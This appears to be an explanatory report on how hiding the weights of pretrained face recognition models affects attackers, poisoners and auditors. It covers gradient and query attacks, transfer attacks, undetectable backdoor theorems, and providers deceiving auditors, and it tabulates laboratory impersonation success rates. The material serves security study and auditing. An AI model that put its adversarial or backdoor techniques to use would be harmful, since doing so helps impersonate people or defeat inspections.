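# Hidden weights in pretrained face recognition models: effects on attackers, poisoners and auditors

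## How third-party face recognition models work and what they hide

Face recognition is the automated comparison of faces in photographs or video, usually to decide whether two images show the same person. Phone makers use it to unlock devices, banks to check new customers against identity documents, border agencies to match travellers to passports, and police forces to look for wanted people in crowds. Many of these organisations buy, license or download the core of the system, a neural network that a supplier has already trained on millions of faces, and add their own cameras, list of people and rule for what counts as a match.

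Training produces a set of weights, the numbers (often tens of millions of them) that determine the network's output for every possible image. Some suppliers publish their weights, while others keep them secret, mainly to protect their investment. Secrecy might also protect the buyer by making the model harder for an attacker to study, but it makes it harder for a researcher or regulator to check whether the model works as well for one group of people as for another. The size of both effects depends on where the weights are in the system and how much an outsider can learn without them.

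### From photograph to decision

A detector first finds the face in each image and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the crop until they fall in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential earlier model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two-thirds of its errors.

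The aligned crop goes into the feature extractor, the pretrained part of the system and the part whose weights are worth hiding. The extractor outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face in later steps. An embedding is also called a "template" or "feature vector" (National Academies, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2024). *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), which argues for abolishing face recognition, counts how much data remains at each step of a typical system: about two million pixel values in the camera frame, five landmarks, 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop, 512 numbers in the embedding, one similarity score and one decision.

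Why should two photographs of one person end up with similar embeddings? Much current work relies on a training method that Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ArcFace*. During training the network has to sort photographs by identity, and the software keeps one reference direction for each person in the training set (in one of their sets, 85,000 people and 5.8 million images). For each photograph it measures the angle between the embedding and every reference direction, and then makes the task artificially harder by adding a margin m to the angle for the right person. The quantity that training tries to shrink is

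L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle to the right person's direction, the sum runs over the angles θ_j to everyone else's, and s is a scaling constant. Deng and colleagues set s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. L shrinks when an embedding moves towards its own person's direction and away from the others, and in their runs the angle to the right direction fell from around 90 degrees to around 30.

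They then throw away the reference directions and keep only the network, which is a 250-megabyte file in the larger version. The finished extractor therefore comes with no list of people to recognise. To enrol someone, the buyer runs a photograph through the extractor and stores the embedding in a gallery, where each face takes up about two kilobytes.

To compare a new embedding x with a stored embedding y, the system computes the cosine of the angle between them:

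cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The result is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If it exceeds a threshold, the system counts the two faces as a match.

This example uses embeddings of three numbers instead of 512. Ana enrols at her office with a photograph whose embedding is (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The next morning, the door camera takes a photograph of her with embedding (1, 2, 2), also of length 3. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8, so the cosine is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. Ana returns on a dark evening wearing a scarf, and later a stranger, Ben, tries the door under her name.

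| At the door | Embedding | Cosine with Ana's stored embedding | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, morning | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 | accept | accept |
| Ana, dark, scarf | (−2, 3, 6) | 0.52 | accept | reject (false non-match) |
| Ben | (2, −2, 1) | 0.44 | accept (false match) | reject |

*City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance framework, uses a threshold of 0.35, and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people at mass gatherings, uses 0.72. Both compare ArcFace embeddings, so much of the gap comes from choices made by the people who deployed them. Drishti's developers chose 0.72 using 200 test pairs, and at that threshold the system still missed about a fifth of the true matches. City Sentinel's 0.35 is near the permissive end of normal practice. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, put the usual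 limit at an angle of 70 degrees, a cosine of about 0.34.

Two rates describe the mistakes in the table. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A threshold can avoid both errors only if the same-person and different-person scores don't overlap, as in this table, where any threshold between 0.44 and 0.52 separates them.

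Ana's door performs one-to-one verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system checks a single pair. In one-to-many search, or identification, the person claims no identity. The system compares the new face with the whole gallery and ranks the entries by similarity, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Many systems list only the candidates above a threshold. Because any enrolled person could be a false match, the expected number of false matches grows with the gallery. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports that an outside laboratory tested its Rekognition service on sharp, well-lit photographs and found a false match rate of at most 0.00012% in each of six demographic groups, or about one in 830,000 comparisons. At that rate, searching a gallery of a million strangers with one photograph would produce an average of 1.2 false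 matches.

### Three forms of supply

A buyer who receives an open weight file has the whole network. Deng and colleagues published their trained models along with the code and the cleaned training data. InsightFace, the supplier behind that code, offers packages of weights on its site, *Enterprise Face & Person AI*. They are free for non-commercial research, and businesses need a paid licence. InsightFace reports more than 20 million downloads of its software. A licence limits what an honest buyer may do with the file, but it doesn't hide anything from an attacker, who can download the file too.

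A compiled library is machine code that the buyer runs on its own computers but cannot easily read. The US standards institute NIST tests models in this form, and its interface shows how little such a library has to reveal. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023), in *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*, ask each developer for a library file with two main functions. One turns an image into a template and also returns the position of the eyes. The other compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The developer chooses the template's format, which may even be zero bytes long, and NIST calculates error rates from the scores. The weights are in the library or the files that come with it, so they are protected only by the effort needed to extract them. A compiled library can still give the buyer usable embeddings, since InsightFace's C/C++ library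 includes a function for extracting features.

An online service keeps the model on the supplier's machines. Customers of AWS's Rekognition send in images and receive a similarity score from 0 to 100, and AWS states that the output never includes face vectors. The customer chooses the score that counts as a match. AWS gives 95 as an example for identity checks and 80 for sorting photographs and films. By default, the service returns only faces that score 80 or more, according to AWS's developer guide. The supplier can also change the model while customers are using it, which is why AWS advises them to retest from time to time.

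The categories overlap. InsightFace also sells closed models, as well as a server that buyers run on their own hardware but query through web requests, as they would an online service.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether hidden weights stop an attack depends on the attack, which security researchers specify with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), the goal may be to get one thing past a system that otherwise works normally, or to make the system useless for everybody. Attackers of face recognition usually have the first goal, which they pursue by impersonation (the system takes the attacker for a particular enrolled person) or obfuscation (it fails to recognise the attacker at all). Capability covers which data the attacker can change and within what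 limits, such as a few pixels in an uploaded file, a pair of printed glasses or a thousand photographs on the web. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the stated goal, and it means little without the threat model.

Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm (including the quantity it minimises), and the learned weights. For attacks on images, they take the features to be the pixels, so everybody knows the feature set. But if a buyer trains its own small classifier on top of a purchased extractor, the features are the embeddings, and knowing which extractor the buyer chose is useful to an attacker.

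| Access | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known, in strict definitions | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, typical case | similar data | known | architecture known | hidden |
| Black-box | attacker's substitute | pixels known | attacker's substitute | attacker's substitute |

The substitutes in the bottom row make up a surrogate model. In a transfer attack, the attacker collects faces that resemble the hidden training data and either trains a surrogate on them or downloads one. The attacker then prepares the attack with full access to the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the hidden model.

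Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the training data, which matters for open weight files. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, includes the training data, so someone who has the model and its weights but not that data has only grey-box access. *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, part of the documentation for the robustness-testing toolkit HEART Library, requires only the architecture, the weights and the ability to compute gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction and strength with which a small change would move the model's output, and computing one on a finished model requires no training data. HEART's definition therefore matches what an attacker can do to a finished model, and by that definition anyone who downloads an open extractor has white-box access to it.

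"Black-box" covers an even wider range. NIST's black-box attacker may be able to query the model, that is, submit images and receive its answers. Demontis and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot query it, which they regard as the most realistic restriction. These attackers are very different to defend against, so it helps to sort them by what the model returns to them.

The most informative systems return an embedding for each query. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, study whether an auditor can tell from embeddings alone that a person's photographs were in the training set. They call this access black-box, or grey-box if the auditor also knows the scale s and margin m from training. Anyone who receives embeddings can compute the similarity of any pair of faces themselves. Other systems return only a similarity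 score, as Rekognition does, or only a decision, as Ana's door does. Kim and colleagues call attacks on these two kinds of system score-based and decision-based. Sometimes the attacker gets no usable feedback, because they have only one attempt or never learn the outcome.

These levels of access differ greatly in how much they reveal. An embedding of 512 four-byte numbers carries up to 16,384 bits, while a yes-or-no decision carries one. With scores, an attacker can make small changes to an image and check whether the score rises. This takes extra queries, but it approximates the gradient that the attacker could have computed directly from the weights. An attack improved step by step using the hidden model's answers is called a query attack. With decisions only, most small changes don't alter the answer, so the attacker has to search for the boundary where "reject" turns into "accept".

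Access also depends on how someone reaches the model. Suppose Ana's employer uses an online service that sells accounts to the public. A person at the door gets only a decision, but the same person can open an account at home and get scores from the same extractor for as many pairs of photographs as they can afford. The employer's system would record no failed attempts. The scores reveal how the extractor behaves, though the employer's threshold and gallery stay hidden.

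### Hidden is not the same as hard to interpret

"Black box" can also describe a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, even with full access to it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes this from a function that is proprietary. Nobody can point to the weights in an open ArcFace model that encode the shape of a nose, even though all of its weights are public. Conversely, a proprietary model isn't necessarily complicated. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and she reports that a model of three simple rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well.

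Access to the weights helps attackers more than auditors. An attacker who has them can compute gradients immediately and doesn't need to understand the model. An auditor who wants to explain why the model confuses two people still has most of the work to do after getting the weights. An auditor who only wants to know how often it confuses them needs neither the weights nor an understanding of the model.

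### When the attacker acts

In an evasion attack, the model has already been trained and the gallery already filled, so the attacker can change only the input image.

Data poisoning happens earlier, either when the supplier collects training data or when the buyer enrols faces. Suppliers typically gather training photographs from the internet, where other people can plant or alter them, and any that end up in the training set affect the weights. At enrolment, a doctored photograph in the buyer's gallery makes the system accept the wrong person without changing the weights, and whoever submits it needs no access to the supplier.

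In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants hidden behaviour in a model before it goes into service and later presents the input that triggers it. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data, but it also says that someone who controls the source code or the weights can plant a backdoor. The person who controls the weights may be the supplier or a contractor hired by the supplier to train the model. An evasion attacker lacks information that the supplier has, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor may be the only person who knows what is in the weights, which the buyer cannot inspect.

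### One purchased model, four views

Suppose Ana's employer has bought a closed extractor as a compiled library and runs it on its own computers. The attacker is an outsider with no accomplice. The supplier has given the auditor a copy of the library, much as suppliers do for NIST.

| | Supplier | Buyer | Attacker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | sees it | a description at most | hidden | a description at most |
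| Architecture and training method | sees them | hidden unless published | hidden unless published | hidden unless published |
| Weights | sees them | has them in unreadable form | hidden | has them in unreadable form |
| Embeddings | sees them for its own images | has templates in the supplier's format | hidden | has templates in the supplier's format |
| Similarity scores | sees them for its own tests | sees them | hidden | sees them for its own images |
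| Threshold | may recommend one | sets it | can guess from attempts | only if the buyer discloses it |
| Gallery | hidden | sees it | hidden, though photographs of enrolled people may be public | only if the buyer discloses it |
| Decisions | hidden | sees them all | sees those on its own attempts | sees none at the door |

The buyer's main advantages over the attacker, shown in the lower half of the table, concern the buyer's own installation. The buyer knows hardly more about the model itself than the attacker does, and an attacker who licenses the same library knows just as much. If the supplier had published the weights, all four parties would have them. If it had sold an online service instead, the buyer would also lack the templates and the unreadable copy of the model.

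South Wales Police scanned crowds with AFR Locate, a system built on the NeoFace algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. Edward Bridges, a member of the public, challenged its use, and the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2020). A witness, Mr Roberts, told the court that the exact makeup, scale and sources of NeoFace's training data were commercially sensitive. He instead described the data as having roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities. The claimant's expert, Dr Jain, replied that without access to the training data, neither he nor the police could say whether the system discriminated.

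The judges declined to decide which of the two was right, and they did not find that NeoFace was biased. They found that the force had never tried to check whether it was, either directly or through independent verification. They wrote that NEC's confidentiality might be understandable, but that it did not allow a public authority to meet its own duty under the Equality Act to consider discrimination. Measuring a bias is easier than tracing its cause. It takes labelled photographs and a working copy of the system, and the force already had the system. Tracing the cause may well require the training data, which Dr Jain's evidence made sound indispensable.

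## What has been proved about models with hidden weights

Ben, the stranger at Ana's door, scores 0.44 against her stored embedding, below her employer's threshold of 0.72. Suppose he can edit the image file before it reaches the extractor, and he wants a higher score without visibly changing his photograph. An aligned colour face of 112 by 112 pixels consists of 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers. For each one, he needs to know whether to raise or lower it, and how much that would change his score.

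### What the weights save an attacker

The gradient g is the list of all 37,632 answers. If Ben makes a small change δ to the image x, the score s changes by roughly the sum of the products of corresponding entries:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g · δ

Among all changes of the same length, the one that points along g makes this sum largest, so the gradient is the best direction for a small step. Someone with the weights can compute the gradient by backpropagation. The software runs the image through the network once and then works backwards from the score, multiplying together the effects that each layer has on the next. One backward pass gives the whole gradient and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary comparisons. Ben would take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

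Without the weights, he can still measure slopes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raised one input value by a small amount h, lowered it by the same amount, and divided the difference between the two results by 2h:

g_i ≈ [ s(x + h·e_i) − s(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h

Here e_i is a change to the i-th value alone. Each value takes two queries, so one complete estimate for Ben's photograph takes 75,264 queries, and an attack of a hundred steps would take about 7.5 million. Chen and colleagues calculated that a 299 by 299 image would take 536,406 queries per estimate, and rejected the plain method because it needed too many.

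Versions that use fewer queries exploit the fact that an attacker rarely needs an accurate gradient. Some attacks use only the sign of each entry. An attacker can also update a few values at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient first, or search fewer dimensions by designing a coarse 32 by 32 pattern and enlarging it to cover the face. That leaves 3,072 numbers to choose and reduces a complete estimate to 6,144 queries, about a twelfth of the original number. However, every successful change may be too fine for the coarse pattern to express. Chen and colleagues' attack on a photograph of a bagel failed at 32 by 32 for this reason, but the failed pattern still showed which parts of the picture mattered, and they used it to guide a finer search. So the 75,264 queries that one straightforward method needs are not a minimum. Laboratory attacks on face models have measured how many queries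 better methods need.

The estimate is somewhat harder to make on a real service. Chen and colleagues set the step h to 0.0001 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, but an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so the smallest step it allows is about 0.004. Rounded scores make the estimate even less precise. A service that returns embeddings makes the attack easier because, although the estimate still takes 75,264 queries, Ben can reuse the answers against every person whose photograph he has.

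When the system returns only decisions, the formula fails, because at a score of 0.44 both queries return "reject" and the difference between them is zero. The attacker has to start from an image that the system already accepts and search along the decision boundary. These attacks use the geometry of the boundary to reduce the number of queries, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), and they generally need more queries to make the change harder to see.

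Could anyone prove that an attacker needs many queries, however clever the method? Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, tried. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but not the training data. The attack counts as a success if it causes at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the model could cause. An attacker who asks q yes-or-no questions can end up with at most 2^q different attacks. If no single attack works on more than a fraction p of the models that training might have produced, then succeeding 99% of the time requires

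q ≥ log₂(0.99 / p)

If p is one in a million, the bound is 20 queries, which would hardly hinder an attacker. Głuch and Urbanke obtained stronger bounds for two artificial tasks. In one, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example has to separate two parallel lines, and the number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples. They have no comparable result for a trained face network. Their set-up also shows that if training involves no randomness, an attacker who has the training data can recompute the weights without any queries.

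### The case for testing with the weights

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A supplier who relies on hidden weights is in effect using them as the key. They make a poor key, because a good one is short, belongs to one user and takes seconds to replace. The weights of a face extractor may fill 250 megabytes, the supplier may send the same file to every customer, and replacing them means training a new model and recomputing every gallery.

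The argument for evaluating a model with white-box access goes further than this analogy. It has four steps:

1. Anyone with a complete copy of a model can compute its answer to any input.
2. That person can therefore run any query attack in private, with no fees and no limit on attempts, and can run any transfer attack as well.
3. A model is robust, within stated limits on how far the input may change, if no change within those limits produces the wrong answer.
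4. So a model that is robust against attackers who have the weights is also robust against attackers who don't.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) make the same point about inspectors: an inspector with the weights can check anything that can be checked by querying the model. This holds if "complete copy" includes everything that affects the decision. A tester who has the extractor but not the employer's threshold or gallery lacks information that an attacker at the door might partly discover.

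A model that fails under a white-box attack may still withstand every attack an outsider can carry out, so white-box results give an upper limit on the danger. A supplier whose model does badly in white-box tests can fairly reply that its customers face weaker attacks. Głuch and Urbanke treat white-box and black-box access as two ends of one scale, which an attacker moves along by querying the model. On that view, hiding the weights increases the number of queries an attacker needs, and the supplier should be able to say roughly by how many.

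A more serious objection is that a white-box attack may fail because the attack is weak rather than because the model is robust. Some training methods make this likely, because they hide the gradient near each training image while leaving the model vulnerable to other changes to the image. Chen and colleagues discuss this problem, called gradient masking, and give the example of defensive distillation, a retraining method that a stronger white-box attack later broke. Głuch and Urbanke note that most defences without a proof have also been broken. Against a model with masked gradients, an attack prepared on an ordinary surrogate might work where a gradient attack on the model itself fails. The white-box test would then make the model look more robust than the surrogate test would, which would appear to contradict step 4.

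It doesn't, because step 4 compares the best attacks at each level of access, and a gradient attack is only one option for a tester who has the weights. The tester can also run transfer and query attacks on the same copy, and count the model as beaten if any attack succeeds. A white-box evaluation done this way can't make the model look more robust than the black-box evaluations it includes. The objection does rule out declaring a model robust because a single gradient attack failed.

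Ruling out all attacks requires a proof about the particular model, and hidden weights can make that proof impossible. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) consider a third party who sees only a model's labels. That person can check whether the model labels an example correctly with one query, but may need many more to check that no small change to the example would alter the label. For some types of model, a finite number of queries is enough. For instance, if a model accepts every number above some unknown cut-off, two queries are enough, one at each end of the permitted range. Ashtiani and colleagues showed that for other types, including some simple ones, no finite number is enough.

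### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

The attackers considered so far have known at most the weights. A supplier who plants a backdoor can also know a secret that no one can work out from the weights.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

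"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for every training procedure, there are backdoors that an inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly detect, provided that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them, so the condition offers a buyer little reassurance. Without the backdoor's key, the inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ, so accuracy tests won't reveal the backdoor. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. An inspector who could read the weights might well notice the added mechanism, since this version does not disguise it.

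Goldwasser and colleagues' second guarantee holds even against an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only a narrow class of models. These networks have one hidden layer, and their first set of weights is random and untrained, a design called Random Fourier Features. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The dishonest trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. They also proved a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption, and describe both results as a proof of concept.

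These theorems also limit what a white-box robustness test can establish. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a tampered model could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though every input has a close neighbour that the model misclassifies. The tester can't find these neighbours without the key. Step 4 above still holds because it concerns true robustness, but no feasible test can confirm that a model is truly robust.

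Buyers can partly protect themselves without finding the backdoor or seeing the weights. They can average the model's answers over several noisy copies of each input, which stops changes smaller than a chosen size from having an effect. More noise blocks larger changes but reduces accuracy, and a supplier who knows the chosen size can plant a backdoor triggered by a larger change. Further training is a less dependable defense. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but the usual training updates don't change it.

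*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) comes closer to face extractors, which have many trained layers, because it covers deep networks. Its results apply when the first layer is random and untrained and compresses its input, the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Digital photographs meet the last condition, but face networks normally fail the first because their first layer is trained. Under these conditions, the trainer can produce pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, which nobody else can feasibly do. In a face extractor, that would mean two different images with nearly the same embedding.

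Unlimited computing power wouldn't help the inspector much. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the statistical distance between the tampered and honest models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At a hundredfold compression that is 0.1, so the best possible inspector would guess right about 55% of the time instead of 50%. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. That backdoor is undetectable, but its key gives the owner no advantage, because an outsider can efficiently produce adversarial inputs at least as strong as those made with the key.

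Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study commonly used kinds of pretrained image classifiers. They change a few weights in the final layers and hide the change under random noise. Their proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the tampered model with a clean model carrying the same noise, not with the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy version is no longer a naturally occurring model. An inspector who rejected any model with noisy weights would catch the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues would count that as a mistake, because the inspector would also reject harmless models that give the same answers as the original, though a cautious buyer might accept those false alarms. Eggen and colleagues' own backdoor for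 similar networks avoids the artificial comparison, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

Planting such a backdoor doesn't seem to require rare skills. Collins and colleagues built the lattice-based version with two standard Python libraries, and none of their statistical tests detected a difference between tampered and clean models. However, they didn't reproduce the hardness argument, and a few failed tests are weak evidence that every test would fail.

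An outsider who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule to about the same accuracy. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

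Kaneko assumes that the defender has the weights and, following Kerckhoffs's principle, knows the training procedure. The central step of the proof uses only the procedure and the labelled examples, which suggests that for this purpose a secret training procedure may hinder a buyer more than secret weights do. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has already collected enough triggers to learn from. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training images to a secret key, or suppliers who control the random numbers or the weights, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems of 2022.

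### Which model answered?

An online service's answer doesn't show which weights produced it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved a version of this in *The Bouncer Problem* for services that explain their decisions. In their example, a bouncer turns someone away from a club because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The person can confirm that they are wearing those shoes and were turned away, but not that the shoes were the reason. For any single yes-or-no decision, half of all possible non-discriminatory rules would have given the same result, and a dishonest service can use one of those to explain its decision instead of the rule it actually applied.

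An auditor can expose the lie with several queries by finding two people who differ only in the forbidden characteristic and get different decisions. A discriminatory service always has such a pair, but in the worst case the auditor must test every possible input to find it. Finding a pair is easier in typical cases. When Le Merrer and Trédan swapped age, sex, employment and foreigner status between real applicants in a German credit dataset, their models changed the decision 4.25% of the time.

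Auditors of a face recognition service may collect answers from a different model than the one customers use. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that may replace its model after the audit, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the provider's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, as large networks nearly are, no strategy for choosing the questions beats picking them at random. A random sample still gives a fair estimate for the audited model, but it does little to limit how the replacement answers other questions.

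A provider can also cheat with a single model by altering a few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit that compares how often two groups get a "yes". With 400 queries split evenly, each altered answer shifts one group's rate by 1/200, so two altered answers can hide a gap of 0.01. If the auditor already knows the model's true answers to 20 of the 400 queries, and the provider can't tell which 20, the chance of catching the provider is, by their formula, 1 − (1 − 2/400)^20, or about 9.5%.

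*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) concludes that an auditor can detect manipulation only by knowing in advance which answers are likely. Face auditors know which photographs show the same person, so they can spot wrong answers. This doesn't help them catch a provider who wants to look good, because that provider will give them right answers, perhaps from a slower and more accurate model than its customers get.

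Companies do respond to being watched. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. They propose making the provider answer a much larger set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use, so that it has to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap. Other researchers use secure hardware or cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced the answers. All of these methods rely on something beyond the answers themselves, and most need the provider's cooperation. They also assume that the auditor is honest, whereas *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) deals with a platform that colludes with an auditor.

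Disclosing the weights doesn't establish that customers get the audited model unless something ties the disclosed file to the machine that serves them. Buyers of a compiled library can check this more easily than customers of an online service, because they can compare a digital fingerprint of the file the auditor tested with that of the file on their own computers, even if they can't read either file.

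### From theorems to a working door

None of these theorems covers a trained face extractor together with its camera, threshold and gallery. "Efficient" and "hard" describe how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, so we can't use them to work out how long it would take to find a backdoor in one 250-megabyte file. The backdoor results show what a dishonest supplier could do, but they contain no evidence about how many suppliers have done it.

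The query counts weight all queries equally, though some are easier to make than others. A guard at Ana's door might step in after the third rejection, while an online account may allow thousands of comparisons for a fee. The calculations also assume that Ben can set each of the 37,632 numbers exactly. If he has to stand in front of a camera, lighting, focus, detection and alignment will change many of them before they reach the extractor. That could spoil a backdoor that depends on exact values, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would make theirs less fragile.

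The largest gap concerns transfer attacks, which may need no queries to the hidden model. Their success depends on how similarly two separately trained face networks respond to the same altered photograph. No theorem here gives that similarity, so researchers have had to measure it.

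## Laboratory attacks on finished models without their weights

To measure how much hiding a model's weights hinders an attacker, researchers simulate attacks on models whose weights they have, both with and without using those weights. The difference between the two success rates estimates how much protection secrecy gives against that attack. The estimate is good only if the simulated attacker knows as little as a real one, and in several of these experiments the attacker had quite a lot of information about the supposedly unknown model.

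### Attacks prepared on another model

Suppose Ben tries a transfer attack on the model at Ana's office, using a public ArcFace model as his surrogate. Networks trained for the same purpose on similar photographs often respond similarly to small changes in an image, but Ben's changes may also exploit quirks of the surrogate that the hidden model doesn't share.

Ben can reduce this problem by preparing the attack on an ensemble of surrogates at once, because a change that fools four different networks is more likely to fool a fifth. He can also use momentum, where each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, so no single gradient has too much influence.

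Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed in *RobFR* that different face networks concentrate on different parts of the same face. At each step of their attack, they therefore blanked out four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks, so that the attack couldn't depend too much on one area. This worked better than three standard attacks in their transfer tests.

RobFR compared 15 ordinary face models, using each in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other 14. Attackers who had the weights hardly needed to alter the image. The largest change the median attack needed to make to any colour value was 1.1 to 1.8 levels out of 256 for obfuscation, depending on the model, and 0.8 to 1.4 levels for impersonation. For transfer attacks, Yang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels and five times as many steps, because they expected these attacks to be harder. They didn't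 measure the smallest change that would transfer, so the larger allowance only roughly indicates how much harder attacks are without the weights.

Attacks transferred best between models with similar architectures, and similar training losses also helped to some extent. Small networks designed for phones were the easiest to fool. FaceNet, which has an unusual architecture and an older training loss, was the worst surrogate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a supplier could limit transfer from common public models by choosing a different architecture and loss. If so, secrecy protects an unusual model better than one that closely follows a published recipe.

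A supplier can also make a model harder to attack without hiding anything. Yang and colleagues retrained models on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. An attacker with the weights then had to change colour values by about 10 levels, more than the researchers had allowed attackers without the weights. The retrained models were less accurate, scoring 91.3% at best, while the ordinary models scored between 98.2% and 99.7%.

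### What each piece of knowledge is worth

An attacker without the weights may still know how the supplier trained the model. In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues tested how much each kind of knowledge helps. They retrained five public face networks, each to identify which of 100 known people a photograph shows. They then simulated attackers with four levels of knowledge about the target model: none, its training data only, its architecture only, and everything.

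Some of these attackers changed the whole image faintly, by up to 8 levels. The others made strong changes to a small area shaped like a face mask, a pair of glasses or a few stickers. All the changes, including the accessories, were digital. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five networks, with 100 test photographs for each.

| Goal and method | Knows nothing | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows everything |
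|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation, faint change | 76 | 79 | 91 | 98 |
| Obfuscation, face mask | 28 | 36 | 68 | 100 |
| Obfuscation, glasses | 11 | 13 | 55 | 99 |
| Obfuscation, stickers | 2 | 3 | 40 | 97 |
| Impersonation, faint change | 16 | 22 | 58 | 97 |
| Impersonation, face mask | 1 | 1 | 7 | 82 |
| Impersonation, glasses | 1 | 1 | 8 | 82 |
| Impersonation, stickers | 0 | 0 | 4 | 80 |

Keeping the model secret protected far better against impersonation than against obfuscation. Attackers with full knowledge of the model achieved both goals almost every time with the faint change. Attackers with no knowledge still succeeded at obfuscation in about three-quarters of attempts, but at impersonation in only about one in six. In RobFR's white-box tests, impersonation took a smaller change than obfuscation on 14 of 15 models, which also suggests that the difference comes from the missing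 weights and not from impersonation being harder in itself.

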